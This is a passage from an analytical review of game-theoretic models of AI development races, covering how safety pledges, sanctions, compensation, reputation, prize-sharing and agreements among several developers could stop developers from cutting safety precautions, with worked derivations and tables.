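With s = 3 and a sanction of 1, for example, a developer gains by cheating up to a risk of 0.75, although developers would jointly gain from safety once the risk exceeds 0.67. The sanction's designer must know roughly how much faster a cheater can go, or choose a sanction severe enough for any plausible speed.

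A very severe penalty is much less dangerous under a pledge than when applied uniformly. In the model, it falls only on developers that sign the pledge and then break it, not on honest signers or on developers that take risks openly without signing. A penalty that would cause serious over-regulation if it applied to everyone can therefore do good. This advantage would shrink if the institution sometimes punished signers that had kept their word, because careful developers might refuse to sign for fear of a mistake.

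The institution in the race model is free to run, whereas real inspectorates cost money. Han's later paper, *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), replaces the race with a prisoner's dilemma and makes those who commit share a fee for maintaining the institution. It examines how to divide a limited budget between encouraging players to join and making those who have joined comply. The race model has no such trade-off because enforcement needs no budget and developers decide whether to join by comparing the results of the race.

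### Which safe developers prevail at high risk

Han and colleagues report that unpledged safe developers dominate in the upper part of zone II and in zone I. Their explanation of the strategies appears to imply a different result, at least when the pledge is free.

Consider an even mix of punishing signers and unpledged safe developers. Each earns 51 against its own kind. When they meet, there is no pledge, so the signer acts UNSAFE and earns 152.4(1 − p_r), while the other developer earns 0.6. Signers are therefore risk-dominant if

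51 + 152.4(1 − p_r) > 51 + 0.6,

which is true at every disaster risk below about 0.996. At p_r = 0.9, signers total 66.2 across the two kinds of opponent and unpledged safe developers total 51.6. An agreement cost would reverse this only if it took at least 7 of the 51 that a signer earns per round.

Even where signing is risk-dominant, it may spread slowly. Above a risk of about 0.67, a newcomer that signs does worse than the unpledged safe developers around it, because it races unsafely against all of them and risks losing everything. At p_r = 0.9, it gets 15.2 while they get 51, and signers do better only once they make up about 42 per cent of the population. An unpledged safe developer among signers fares even worse, earning 0.6, and unpledged safe developers would need to make up about 58 per cent of the population to do better than signers.

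Each population, once established, is therefore extremely stable. At p_r = 0.75 and β = 1, a single newcomer of either type has less than a one in 10^50 chance of converting the other population. In ordinary computer arithmetic, a population that changes this rarely is indistinguishable from one that never changes, so a program may assign the long-run shares more or less arbitrarily. This could explain why the reported dominance of unpledged safe developers begins partway through zone II, near the point where they can first resist signers. This is only a conjecture, and the simulation may have used payoffs that differ from those described.

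An appendix to the pledge paper describes a variant in which some signers act SAFE whether or not a pledge is in force. The captions list these as cheating signers, but this must be a misprint for non-punishing signers, since cheats by definition act UNSAFE. Han and colleagues report that the two kinds of honest signer together dominate this variant at high risk. That result is closer to what the payoffs imply, although unpledged safe developers should also keep a share of the population, because they would earn the same as non-punishing signers that are always safe.

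The discrepancy hardly affects the total amount of safety, because signers and unpledged safe developers would each, as a whole population, act SAFE in every race and earn 51. If unpledged safe developers take over, the pledge falls out of use once the danger is great enough to make developers careful without it, whereas if signers take over, the pledge remains in force, along with their threat to race unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign.

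When the risk is high, that threat is a poor policy. At p_r = 0.9, a signer would earn 51 instead of 15.2 by acting SAFE towards a rival that has refused the pledge but is safe anyway. It does not do so because it knows only that the rival refused, and so cannot tell a careful company that dislikes signing agreements from one that intends to cut corners. Independent evidence of a rival's precautions would let signers treat the two kinds of company differently.

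### Catching a cheat

The model assumes that signers and institutions always detect cheating, so a developer that breaks the pledge in one round suffers the sanction in the next. In the original race that Han and colleagues modelled, unsafe development could go unnoticed.

A simple extension shows how much detection the pledge needs. Suppose that an institution either catches a cheat at once, with probability q, and leaves it with almost nothing, or never catches it. A developer surrounded by honest signers then gains nothing by cheating if

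(1 − q) × 152.4(1 − p_r) < 51.

At p_r = 0.6, the chance of catching a cheat, q, has to be only about 17 per cent. At the lower edge of the dilemma zone (zone II), it has to be about 50 per cent. That figure is roughly the same for any speed advantage, because a cheat that escapes there can expect a prize worth twice what it would get by sharing honestly. An institution that catches half of all cheats could therefore protect the pledge throughout the zone, as long as it acts early.

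In a race that one developer wins outright, a sanction must come early enough to stop a cheat from winning. If the sanction cuts the cheat's speed by 1 (s_β = 1), an institution has about 50 rounds to act. By then the cheat has completed 75 of its 100 steps, and even at a speed of 0.5 it finishes no later than its rival. A peer that loses 0.3 of its own speed by punishing has to act within about 36 rounds. These limits assume that the sanction can slow the cheat down but cannot take away the prize afterwards. They are hard to meet in software, where outsiders may see little of a developer's precautions or progress until the product appears.

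*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* gives examples of cooperation between AI developers, including consortia that share safety benchmarks and evaluation platforms, and joint red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. The survey presents these as evidence that AI development need not be an arms race. They could also give signers a way to check on each other during development, though a benchmark is better at showing how a finished system performs than whether its developer skipped a precaution.

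The same survey criticises existing models for concentrating on races in which the winner takes everything, when different AI systems may coexist and serve different customers. In the race model, a lead of half a step wins the entire prize, so a sanction that removes almost all of a cheat's advantage can still fail. If a close second place also earned a good return, cheating would be less tempting, and a weaker or slightly later sanction might be enough.

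### Closer to hard law than to soft law

Han and colleagues' pledge is voluntary only in that developers choose whether to sign it. Once both parties accept it, it is binding. Lawyers use "soft law" for standards that governments do not directly enforce, such as professional guidelines and codes of conduct. Han and colleagues note that soft law often relies on indirect pressure, for instance from insurers, research funders or journals. They place their pledge closer to regulation that the law enforces, and in their conclusion they call it a voluntary "hard law" mechanism.

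This limits how far the results apply to ordinary corporate promises. A company that can withdraw its published safety policy without penalty resembles a signer in the version with no sanction, where cheats soon take over whenever the risk is below 0.67. The favourable results require an agreement that takes effect only when the rival has also accepted it, and someone able to slow down a developer that breaks it.

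Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce the pledge. They contrast their pledge with the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share extraordinarily large profits with society, which they say would require substantial new legal infrastructure. But a contract depends on a court that can establish what happened inside a company and act before the race is over. Because the developers may be in different countries, Han and colleagues expect the enforcing institution to be international, and no existing court obviously has that role.

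They also compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine developer can earn the prize only after the authorities approve its product, so it has to show that it followed the safety procedures. In most cases, they write, the winner of an AI race can deploy its system and collect the profit without such approval. Where approval is required, skipping safety procedures does not win the prize, so a pledge is less necessary. Unlike a pledge, the requirement also applies to developers that would have refused to sign.

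## Compensation, reputation and the cost of reaching an agreement

In the race model, the sanction has to slow a cheat before the cheat wins. In other models of agreements, penalties such as a payment to the injured party or the loss of future partners can come later. These models also show how much an agreement can cost to arrange before it stops being worthwhile.

### Compensation fixed in advance

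*The emergence of commitments and cooperation* (2012) found that players learn to cooperate if the penalty for breaking a deal is large enough compared with the cost of managing it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, gave exact limits for both quantities in a prisoner's dilemma that two players play once. Cooperating costs a player k and gives its partner a larger benefit, v. (The original letters are c and b, which have other meanings in the race.)

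Before the game, a player can propose that both cooperate. The proposer pays the agreement cost, ε. If the partner accepts and then defects, it owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the partner refuses, they do not play and both get nothing.

There are five strategies:

- Proposers offer a deal and cooperate if the partner accepts.
- Cooperators accept any deal, and cooperate with or without one.
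- Defectors refuse every deal and always defect.
- Fake signers accept a deal and defect anyway.
- Accepters keep any deal that someone else proposes, but never propose one themselves. Without a deal, they defect.

The table gives the row player's payoffs for v = 2 and k = 1, the values used in the published figures. When two proposers meet, only one of them pays ε, so each pays ε/2 on average.

| Player | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake signer | Accepter |
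|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 − ε/2 | 1 − ε | 0 | δ − 1 − ε | 1 − ε |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake signer | 2 − δ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepter | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on ε comes from the accepters. They get the full benefit of a proposer's deal without paying for it, but they defect against each other. Proposers are risk-dominant over them if

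(1 − ε/2) + (1 − ε) > 1 + 0,

so ε has to be below 2/3. The limit on δ comes from the fake signers. Proposers are risk-dominant over them if

(1 − ε/2) + (δ − 1 − ε) > (2 − δ) + 0,

which means that δ must exceed 1 + 3ε/4. For any benefit and cost of cooperation, the two conditions are

ε < 2(v − k)/3 and δ > k + 3ε/4.

Proposers cannot take over the population permanently, even when both conditions are met. Cooperators do slightly better than proposers because they never give up any payoff to arrange a deal, so they sometimes take over. Defectors, fake signers and accepters all exploit cooperators, and proposers then displace all three. With ε = 0.25, δ = 4, β = 0.1 and 100 players, the payoffs imply that the population consists of proposers about 68 per cent of the time and of cooperators about 5 per cent.

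Once the compensation δ is above its threshold, raising it further makes little difference. The agreement cost ε matters more, because when it passes its limit, accepters take over, followed by defectors. Han and colleagues compared prior agreements with a strategy that punishes defectors without one. With a cost of about 0.05, the punishment strategy needed a penalty of about 14 to produce as much cooperation. At high costs, punishment produces more cooperation, because accepters can avoid paying for agreements but cannot avoid being punished.

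One reason compensation works well is that the injured party receives it. If the cheat instead paid a fine to somebody else, δ would disappear from the proposer's side of the second inequality, and the fine would have to exceed 2k + 3ε/2, exactly twice the threshold for compensation. Han and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their payoffs.

The model also covers cases where cheats cannot always be made to pay compensation. If a proposer recovers compensation δ with probability p, then pδ must exceed the threshold. With ε = 0.25 the threshold is about 1.19, so a compensation of 4 would be enough even if proposers recovered it three times in ten.

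Proposers can also insist that the partner pays half the cost, and refuse to play otherwise. The conditions then become

ε < 2(v − k) and δ > k + ε/4.

The agreement can now cost three times as much, because an accepter has to pay half the cost or go without a deal. Han and colleagues found that proposers who pay the whole cost themselves do slightly better only when deals are almost free.

In this model, a proposer can walk away from a partner that refuses the deal and lose nothing. A company in a race usually cannot, because a rival that refuses a safety pledge is still competing for the same prize. Signers in the race model therefore respond to a refusal by racing unsafely.

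### How much a pledge can cost in the race

In the race model, Han and colleagues leave open both the size of the agreement cost and when a signer incurs it. They say the cost arises because signers give up other choices, which suggests that a signer incurs it only while a pledge is in force. But they attach it to the act of committing, which happens even if the rival then refuses.

The two readings give different limits. The calculations in the rest of this subsection extend the published model and are not results from it. At p_r = 0.6, two safe developers average 51 per round and two unsafe ones 30.8. If signers pay only for a pledge that takes effect, they are risk-dominant over open risk-takers when

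(51 − ε) + 30.8 > 30.8 + 30.8,

so ε must be below 20.2. If they pay for every offer, including those that the rival turns down, the condition is

(51 − ε) + (30.8 − ε) > 30.8 + 30.8,

and the limit falls to 10.1. The table gives the limits at other levels of risk.

| Disaster risk | Highest ε if signers pay only for pledges in force | Highest ε if signers pay for every offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
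| 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 20.2 | 10.1 |
| 0.7 | 27.9 | 14.0 |

These limits are high in the middle of the dilemma zone (zone II). A cost of 20.2 per round adds up to 2,020 over the race, about two fifths of the 5,000 that each safe developer gets from the prize. Near the lower edge of the zone, where developers gain little from safety, even a modest cost can stop them from signing.

If signers bear the cost only for pledges in force, their joint interest is not harmed, because they stop signing exactly when a pledge would leave them worse off. But if they bear it for every offer, they can fail to reach agreements that would have benefited them. For example, with ε = 15 and p_r = 0.6, two signers would each gain 5.2 per round after the cost, yet open risk-takers are risk-dominant.

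When signers pay for every offer, they also need a critical mass again. With ε = 5, a lone signer among open risk-takers averages 25.8, while the risk-takers get 30.8. Signers do better only once they make up about a quarter of the population. It would therefore help to keep the early stages of an agreement cheap and leave most of the expense until both sides have accepted.

It also matters who bears the cost. Suppose one developer has to propose the pledge and bear its whole cost, while others will accept but never propose. At p_r = 0.6, proposers are risk-dominant over these accepters only if the total cost is below about 13.5 per round. If both parties split the cost equally, the pledge can cost up to 40.4 in total, about three times as much, which is the same ratio as in the prisoner's dilemma.

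A small cost of reaching an agreement does not deter signers from cheating, because honest and cheating signers both bear it. But it can help once cheating is common, because it leaves cheats worse off than developers who take risks openly without signing. Those developers can then replace the cheats, and honest signers can in turn replace them.

Part of the cost may be legal, since rivals that negotiate with each other may draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Other parts, such as drafting terms and arranging inspections, need not be repeated for every interaction. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found that a high arrangement cost does less damage when players meet repeatedly, because one agreement serves several interactions. This is an argument for a lasting agreement among AI developers that covers successive systems.

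### Agreements in which one party takes the poorer option

Under a safety pledge, every party promises the same thing, but some agreements work only if the parties do different things. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models two firms that each choose between a more profitable and a less profitable technology. If both choose the same one, they compete and each gets only a fraction, α, of that technology's benefit, so a low α means fierce competition.

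In the main example, a firm that has the better technology to itself earns 5, and a firm that has the poorer one to itself earns 1. If both choose the better one and α is 0.5, each earns 2. They would earn 6 in total instead of 4 if they chose different technologies, but neither wants to be the one that earns 1.

The agreement solves this by having the firm with the better technology compensate the other for keeping its side of the deal. This payment is separate from the penalty for cheating. Ogbo and colleagues call the deal fair if both firms end up with the same amount after the proposer has paid ε. With ε = 1, a proposer that takes the better technology pays its partner 1.5, and both end up with 2.5.

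This payment also divides the cost of the agreement equally, so accepters no longer have an advantage over proposers. Firms that propose fair deals are risk-dominant over all the others if ε is less than the total gain from choosing different technologies (6 − 4 = 2 in the example) and δ is large enough. More expensive agreements are worthwhile only in more competitive markets. Proposers prevail when α is below 0.658 if ε is 0.1, below 0.583 if ε is 1, and below 0.5 if ε is 2.

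Agreements can also make firms worse off. Ogbo and colleagues found that when competition was mild and selection weak, the average payoff was sometimes lower with agreements than without them. At α = 0.7, for instance, two firms that both take the better technology earn 3.2 each, while a fair deal gives each less than 3. Weak selection lets firms keep making such deals longer.

In a version with groups of five, payments even out the profits from the two technologies, but only proposers bear the cost, ε, of arranging the deal. When the better technology has room for two firms and α = 0.5, proposers are risk-dominant over firms that take the better technology and refuse to join a deal, as long as ε is below 12. The limit falls to 1.05 against accepters, which join a deal if one is proposed but otherwise take the better technology. Firms that leave others to arrange an agreement can therefore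 be a much greater obstacle than firms that refuse to join one.

The compensation for δ can be small in the two-firm model because fake signers have little to gain. They break the deal by choosing the same technology as their partner, which hurts both. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) includes a more tempting way to cheat, in which a firm takes the better technology, leaves its partner with the poorer one, and then doesn't pay the compensation. With the same profits and ε = 1, now split between the firms, the cheat gets 4.5 and its partner 0.5, instead of 2.5 each.

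In this later model, an institution has a fixed budget per firm to reward those that keep the agreement or penalise those that break it. It can also use part of the budget to pay firms to join. Rewards produced more coordination than penalties when the whole budget went on compliance, but not always when the institution split it between compliance and joining, although Ogbo and colleagues conclude that rewards are consistently better. Where the better technology was much more profitable, penalties produced up to 7.5 percentage points more coordination. Where the two technologies were closer in profit, rewards produced up to 31 points more, but at one division of the budget penalties produced 11 points more.

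Rewards have an advantage in the model because they encourage firms both to join the pledge and to keep it, whereas a firm can avoid the penalty by not joining. But the comparison understates the cost of rewards. If every AI company kept a safety pledge, the institution would have to pay all of them, so its spending on rewards would be highest when it had nobody to penalise.

### Reputation in place of a fine

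Compensation requires an authority that can force cheats to pay. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) asked whether an agreement could survive without such an authority if cheats lost the trust of others. Han and colleagues had suggested damaging a developer's public reputation as one way to punish cheating in the race.

In Krellner and Han's model, 100 players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner b. Each player first decides whether it is willing to promise cooperation. A joint commitment exists only if both are willing, and each then pays an arrangement cost, c_a. All the other players watch, and they think well of a player that cooperates under a commitment and badly of one that defects. If there is no commitment, they draw no conclusion from either player's behaviour.

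A player can always commit, never commit, or commit only with partners it trusts. It can also always cooperate, never cooperate, or cooperate only under a commitment. These choices combine into nine strategies. The most successful strategy is to commit only with trusted partners, cooperate under a commitment, and defect without one.

Cooperation was frequent, above 70 per cent in almost all cases, wherever

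b − 1 > c_a.

The left side of the condition is each player's gain from mutual cooperation, so the condition has the same form as the limit on ε when signers in the race incur a cost only for pledges in force. In one example, b is 5.5, c_a is 1 and observers misjudge one action in a hundred. A single careful player among 99 defectors has about a 97 per cent chance of converting them all. When b is 1.5, the gain of 0.5 is less than the arrangement cost, and players stop cooperating.

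Observers in Krellner and Han's model ignore what happens outside commitments, so a player can refuse a partner it distrusts without damaging its own reputation. In earlier models of reputation, a player who defected against someone it considered dishonest would look bad to an observer who considered that person honest, and such disagreements could spread until cooperation broke down. Krellner and Han's observers need to agree only on whether a commitment existed, which for AI companies would favour pledges with a public list of signatories and a definite start date.

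The system never eliminates cheats. Careful players sometimes distrust an honest partner by mistake and miss the benefit of cooperating. Players that commit with everyone avoid this loss, so they gradually become more common while nearly everybody is honest, but they are easy to exploit. In the same example, a single cheat that chooses its victims by reputation has about an 87 per cent chance of taking over a population of these trusting players, but almost no chance of taking over a population of careful ones.

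Cooperation also declined somewhat when b was very large compared with c_a. Careful players then lose more when they wrongly distrust a partner, so trusting players become more common, and then cheats do too. Krellner and Han suggest that spending more than necessary on an agreement, as people do on weddings, might sometimes help. They did not let players choose how much to spend, so they could not test whether such spending would last.

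Krellner and Han assume that everyone sees every interaction and knows for certain who has made a commitment. Observers in their model can still mistake cooperation for defection, and a 5 per cent rate of such mistakes considerably reduced cooperation where benefits were high. Safety work inside a company is much harder to observe than the interactions in the model, and Krellner and Han leave open whether cooperation would survive if players missed some interactions.

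Reputation also deters cheating only if the cheat will need partners again. A rough calculation for the AI race, which goes beyond the published models, assumes that a developer caught cheating can still compete but never finds another partner for a pledge. At p_r = 0.6, cheating an honest signer raises a developer's average payoff from 51 to 61.0, but in every later race it would get 30.8 instead of 51. The loss outweighs the gain if the developer expects, on average, at least 0.5 further races of the same kind. This threshold rises to two races at p_r = 0.5 and to more than eight at p_r = 0.4.

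Reputation is therefore weakest in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where cheating brings the largest gain and later pledges are worth least. If the prize is a commanding position that ends the competition, there may be no later race. A company could still lose customers, employees or investors, but the model does not include these losses.

### Sharing the prize

Developers cheat to win the whole prize, so another approach is to make winning less valuable. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) worked out how much of its profits a company that signed such a clause would donate. The share would depend on the company's profits as a proportion of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

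| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits within this band to donate |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. If the company thinks it has only a 1 per cent chance of such profits, the expected cost of signing is small. They put its present value at about $650 million, for a commitment that would then continue every year. This low expected cost gives companies a reason to sign early, before anyone knows who will win.

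The clause is meant to spread the benefits of AI and help people who lose their jobs. It would do little to make the race safer. If every winner gave away half its prize, whether it won alone or shared first place, the dilemma zone in the race model would run from a disaster risk of 0.34 to 0.77, compared with 0.34 to 0.78 without the donation. If winners gave away 90 per cent, the zone would run from 0.37 to 0.75. The donation reduces the rewards for safe and unsafe development by the same proportion, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

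The rising rates in O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal have slightly more effect, because a company that wins alone falls into a higher band than two companies that share the prize. If the prize is $5 trillion in their example, a sole winner keeps about $4.51 trillion, while two joint winners keep about $2.48 trillion each. If the small income terms are left out, this lowers the top of the dilemma zone from 0.78 to 0.76.

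The result is very different if the money goes to the losing developer. Suppose a winner that escapes disaster gives its rival a share f of the prize. The following derivation extends Han and colleagues' model and leaves out b and c, which are small.

A safe developer still averages B/2W against another safe one. Against an unsafe rival it now receives (1 − p_r)f·sB/W, because the rival finishes after W/s rounds and has a prize to share only if it avoids disaster. The unsafe developer keeps (1 − p_r)(1 − f)sB/W. Two unsafe developers finish together and average (1 − p_r)sB/2W each, as before. Safety is therefore risk-dominant if

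B/2W + (1 − p_r)f·sB/W > (1 − p_r)(1 − f)sB/W + (1 − p_r)sB/2W.

Multiplying by 2W/B and collecting the terms gives

1 > (1 − p_r)s(3 − 4f),

or

p_r > 1 − 1/(s(3 − 4f)).

With f = 0, this is the original upper boundary of the dilemma zone. With f = 1/2, it becomes 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary, so the zone disappears. The table shows the effect of intermediate values of f when s = 1.5. The last column gives the risk below which a developer would gain by racing unsafely even if it knew its rival would be safe.

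| Rival's share of the prize | Top of the dilemma zone | A developer gains against a safe rival below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An equal split works because a developer no longer gains anything by finishing first. An unsafe developer gets half the prize whether or not its rival is safe, so it races unsafely only when two unsafe developers would do better than two safe ones. This happens in zone III, where fast development continues as before. At p_r = 0.6, a little over a third of the prize would be enough.

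In the model, only an unsafe developer with a safe rival wins alone. The rival's share therefore has the same effect as compensation for a broken pledge, but nobody has to prove that the winner was unsafe. This is a considerable advantage over a speed penalty, which works only if someone detects the cheating early in the race.

Prize-sharing has a weakness outside the model, where a company may win because it has better engineers and not because it ignored safety. Sharing would take money from that company too. If both companies expected half the prize whatever they did, each might leave the work to the other. This problem does not arise in the model because every developer works at full effort and can go faster only by ignoring safety. An agreement between competitors to divide their profits would probably also raise objections under competition law.

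The winner has to pay after the race, when it has the most to lose by keeping its promise and may be powerful enough to resist a claim. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could avoid the Windfall Clause through loopholes or accounting, or break it outright. They think careful drafting and monitoring could prevent some of this, but that the clause probably cannot stop a company from deliberately ignoring its legal commitments. A promise to pay a rival half the prize would involve much larger sums, so the winner would be more tempted to avoid or break it.

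## Agreements among more than two developers

The pledge in the race model has two parties, but several companies compete at the frontier of AI. A pledge among some of them leaves the others free to race. Han and colleagues expected larger groups to give broadly the same result and left group pledges to later work. Existing models of group agreements concern public goods, where members contribute to something that benefits the whole group. Only some of these models' results apply to a race.

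### A race with more competitors

In a supplement to their original race model, Han and colleagues let N developers compete. The unsafe developers finish first and share the prize. If k developers are safe, each unsafe one averages (1 − p_r)sB/((N − k)W) per round, leaving out the small income terms. Safe developers share the prize only if all N are safe, in which case each averages B/(NW) per round.

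For groups, risk dominance compares what two strategies earn in total across every possible mix of the two. Safe developers win something in only one mix, so their total is B/NW. Unsafe developers win in every mix that includes them, and their total is (1 − p_r)(sB/W)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). Writing H_N for the sum in the last bracket, safety is risk-dominant if

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s).

With two developers, H_N is 1.5 and the condition is 1 − 1/(3s), as before. The boundary between zones II and III stays at 1 − 1/s, because the N developers split the prize equally whether all are safe or all are unsafe. The table uses s = 1.5. Its last column, which follows from the same payoffs, gives the risk below which a developer gains by racing unsafely when all its rivals are safe.

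| Developers | Dilemma zone begins | Dilemma zone ends | A developer gains against safe rivals below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Zone I, where safe behaviour prevails without intervention, shrinks towards nothing as the number of developers grows. With five developers and p_r = 0.6, each averages 20 per round if all are safe and 12 if all are unsafe. A single unsafe developer among four safe ones averages 60, three times what it would get by being safe. With two developers, being unsafe while the other is safe raises the payoff only from 50 to 60. The lone unsafe developer averages 60 in both cases, but an equal share of the prize is smaller when more developers split it.

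A larger group is also more likely to include an unsafe developer. At p_r = 0.9, safe developers in a two-way race do better than unsafe ones once they make up about 17 per cent of the population. In a five-way race they need to make up nearly 90 per cent, because one unsafe rival is enough to stop them winning the prize.

Adding developers has a different effect on long races, in which income along the way outweighs the prize. Each developer pays for its own precautions and the market has a fixed size, so more developers means more total spending on safety but no more total revenue. With b = 6, c = 1 and nobody checking on unsafe developers, safety is in the joint interest of two developers when p_r is above 0.33, but five developers jointly benefit from it only when p_r is above 0.83. This depends on the assumption that extra competitors do not enlarge the market.

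### How many signers are enough

Many treaties take effect before everyone has joined. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55. But a convention on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by every negotiating party. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts cite these examples in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games* and ask what minimum number of participants a group should require.

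In the model, each of N players can contribute 1 to a common fund. The fund grows by a factor m (r in the original), which is greater than 1 but smaller than N, and all players share it equally, including those who contributed nothing. Each player gets back only m/N of its own contribution, so it does better by not contributing, although all would gain if all contributed.

Before the game, proposers split the agreement cost, ε, among themselves and ask the other players to commit. The game goes ahead if at least F players, including the proposers, commit. Otherwise the proposers call it off and everyone gets nothing. Fake signers and accepters behave as they do in agreements between two players, and each fake signer owes compensation, δ. Refusers neither commit nor contribute.

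Proposers are risk-dominant over accepters if

ε < (m − 1)/H_N,

and over refusers if

ε < (m + F − N − 1)/(1/F + 1/(F+1) + … + 1/N).

The second condition requires m + F > N + 1, so proposers must require more signers when the fund is less productive. For groups of five, the limits on ε are as follows.

| Minimum number of signers (F) | Limit against refusers, m = 3 | Limit against refusers, m = 4 |
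|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None: proposers fail at any cost | None: proposers fail at any cost |
| 3 | None: proposers fail at any cost | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Limit against accepters, for any F | 0.88 | 1.31 |

A small compensation can be enough to make proposers risk-dominant over fake signers. With m = 3 and ε = 0.25, the compensation δ must exceed about 0.25, a quarter of a contribution. As in two-player agreements, raising compensation well beyond the threshold adds little cooperation.

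Requiring all five players to sign gives the best protection against refusers, but it is not always the most successful policy, because one refuser then prevents the rest from gaining anything. When m = 4, three signers earn 1.4 each before the agreement cost, even with two refusers sharing the proceeds. Han and colleagues found that the best minimum number of signers rises as the agreement cost increases and the fund becomes less productive. With m = 3 and ε = 0.25, the best minimum is four out of five.

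The model also covers agreements that last several rounds. If some signers fail to contribute, the proposers can claim compensation and stop, or continue with those who did. With ε = 0.25, proposers could be lenient in agreements of fewer than about 10 rounds. Beyond about 40 rounds, they had to be as strict about contributions as about signatures.

A minimum below N works here because contributors benefit from one another even when somebody refuses. In a race that one developer wins outright, they do not. Suppose that a pledge binds its signers to act SAFE once F of N developers have signed, and that signers race unsafely if fewer sign. Putting this rule into Han and colleagues' N-developer race, which they did not do, makes signers risk-dominant over open risk-takers when

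p_r > 1 − 1/(s(1 + N·H_(N−F))),

where H_0 is zero. With five developers and s = 1.5, the thresholds are:

| Signers needed | Signers are risk-dominant when p_r is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.94 |

If the pledge requires only four of the five developers to sign, it loses almost all its benefit, because the fifth can then race against four safe rivals and win. The pledge has to include every developer that could finish first, but it can leave out those too far behind to win.

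When an agreement requires every developer in a race to sign, developers still sign when safety is in their joint interest, as they do in pairs, but this outcome is harder to reach. At p_r = 0.6 and β = 1, one signer's chance of converting 99 open risk-takers falls from about 26 per cent in two-way races to about 3 per cent in five-way races, because signers in a five-way race gain nothing until five of them meet. Developers may also disagree about the risk, in which case the one who judges it lowest effectively decides for the whole group. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of judging the risk high enough to sign, all will sign 81 per cent of the time in a group of two, 59 per cent in a group of five and 35 per cent in a group of ten.

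Enforcement also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. With N developers, the chance of catching a cheat early has to exceed 1 − 1/(Ns(1 − p_r)). At p_r = 0.6, this threshold is 17 per cent for two developers and 67 per cent for five. At the lower edge of the dilemma zone, it is 50 per cent for two and 80 per cent for five.

Relying on rivals to punish cheats also gives each signer in a larger group a reason to let another do it. In a pair, a signer that gives up 0.3 of its speed to slow a cheat by 1 goes on to win. In a group of five with one cheat and one punisher, the three other honest signers keep their full speed and finish ahead of the punisher. This incentive to leave punishment to others strengthens the case for an outside institution.

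### Excluding outsiders or restricting their share

Signers that cannot persuade everyone to join may be able to reduce what outsiders get. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014), in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?*, compared two ways to do this. Avoiders call off the project unless everyone signs, which is the rule F = N above. Restricters go ahead regardless, but pay an extra cost, ε_R, to limit each refuser to a fraction ψ of what a committed player receives. The committed players divide the rest. The fraction ψ ranges from 0, where refusers get nothing, to 1, where there is no restriction.

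The main example uses groups of five, with m = 3, ε = 0.25 and δ = 2. The population consists of avoiders 64 per cent of the time. Restricters that pay 0.5 to limit refusers to a quarter of a normal share do slightly better, at 70 per cent. If the same payment only halves the refusers' share, restricters fall to 36 per cent and refusers rise to 50 per cent.

For these values, the published condition implies that restriction beats avoidance when ψ is below about a third. If restriction costs more than about 3.3, even complete exclusion does not justify the cost. Restriction becomes more attractive in larger groups because more signers share its cost, while avoiders do worse because a larger group is more likely to contain a refuser. With ε_R = 2, for instance, refusers dominate in small groups, but restricters dominate once groups are large enough.

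Avoidance has no direct equivalent in an AI race, because the race goes on whether or not everyone signs. Restriction is possible if someone controls what a developer that hasn't signed needs, such as advanced chips, cloud computing or access to a large market.

The race payoffs indicate how severe it would have to be. If four of five developers have signed and are safe, the fifth gains nothing by staying out if restriction leaves it with less than

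1/(Ns(1 − p_r))

of the prize it wins. At p_r = 0.6 this is one third, and at the lower edge of the dilemma zone it is one fifth. A restriction that cut an outsider's winnings by half would therefore not be enough in either case.

Severe restrictions can also bring back over-regulation. At p_r = 0.2, five unsafe developers have an average payoff of 24 each and five safe ones 20, so they do better as a group by racing. But if a developer outside the pledge could keep less than a sixth of its winnings, each developer would stay in an existing pledge as long as the others did. The optional pledge relied on developers being free to refuse without penalty, and restrictions remove that freedom.

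### One central agreement or several separate ones

In the models above, players who want an agreement arrange it and bear the cost themselves. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, compares this with having a third party collect everyone's commitments, again in a public goods game. It finds that using a third party can produce much more cooperation. But the third party is benevolent or costs nothing to use, so part of the advantage comes from removing the cost of arranging an agreement.

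A central body could still help if it charged the full cost, because it could split that cost among all the signers. With five players and m = 3, proposers who bear the cost themselves lose out to accepters once ε passes 0.88. If everyone must pay an equal share before the project starts, nobody can benefit without paying, and the public goods payoffs allow a total cost of up to 10.

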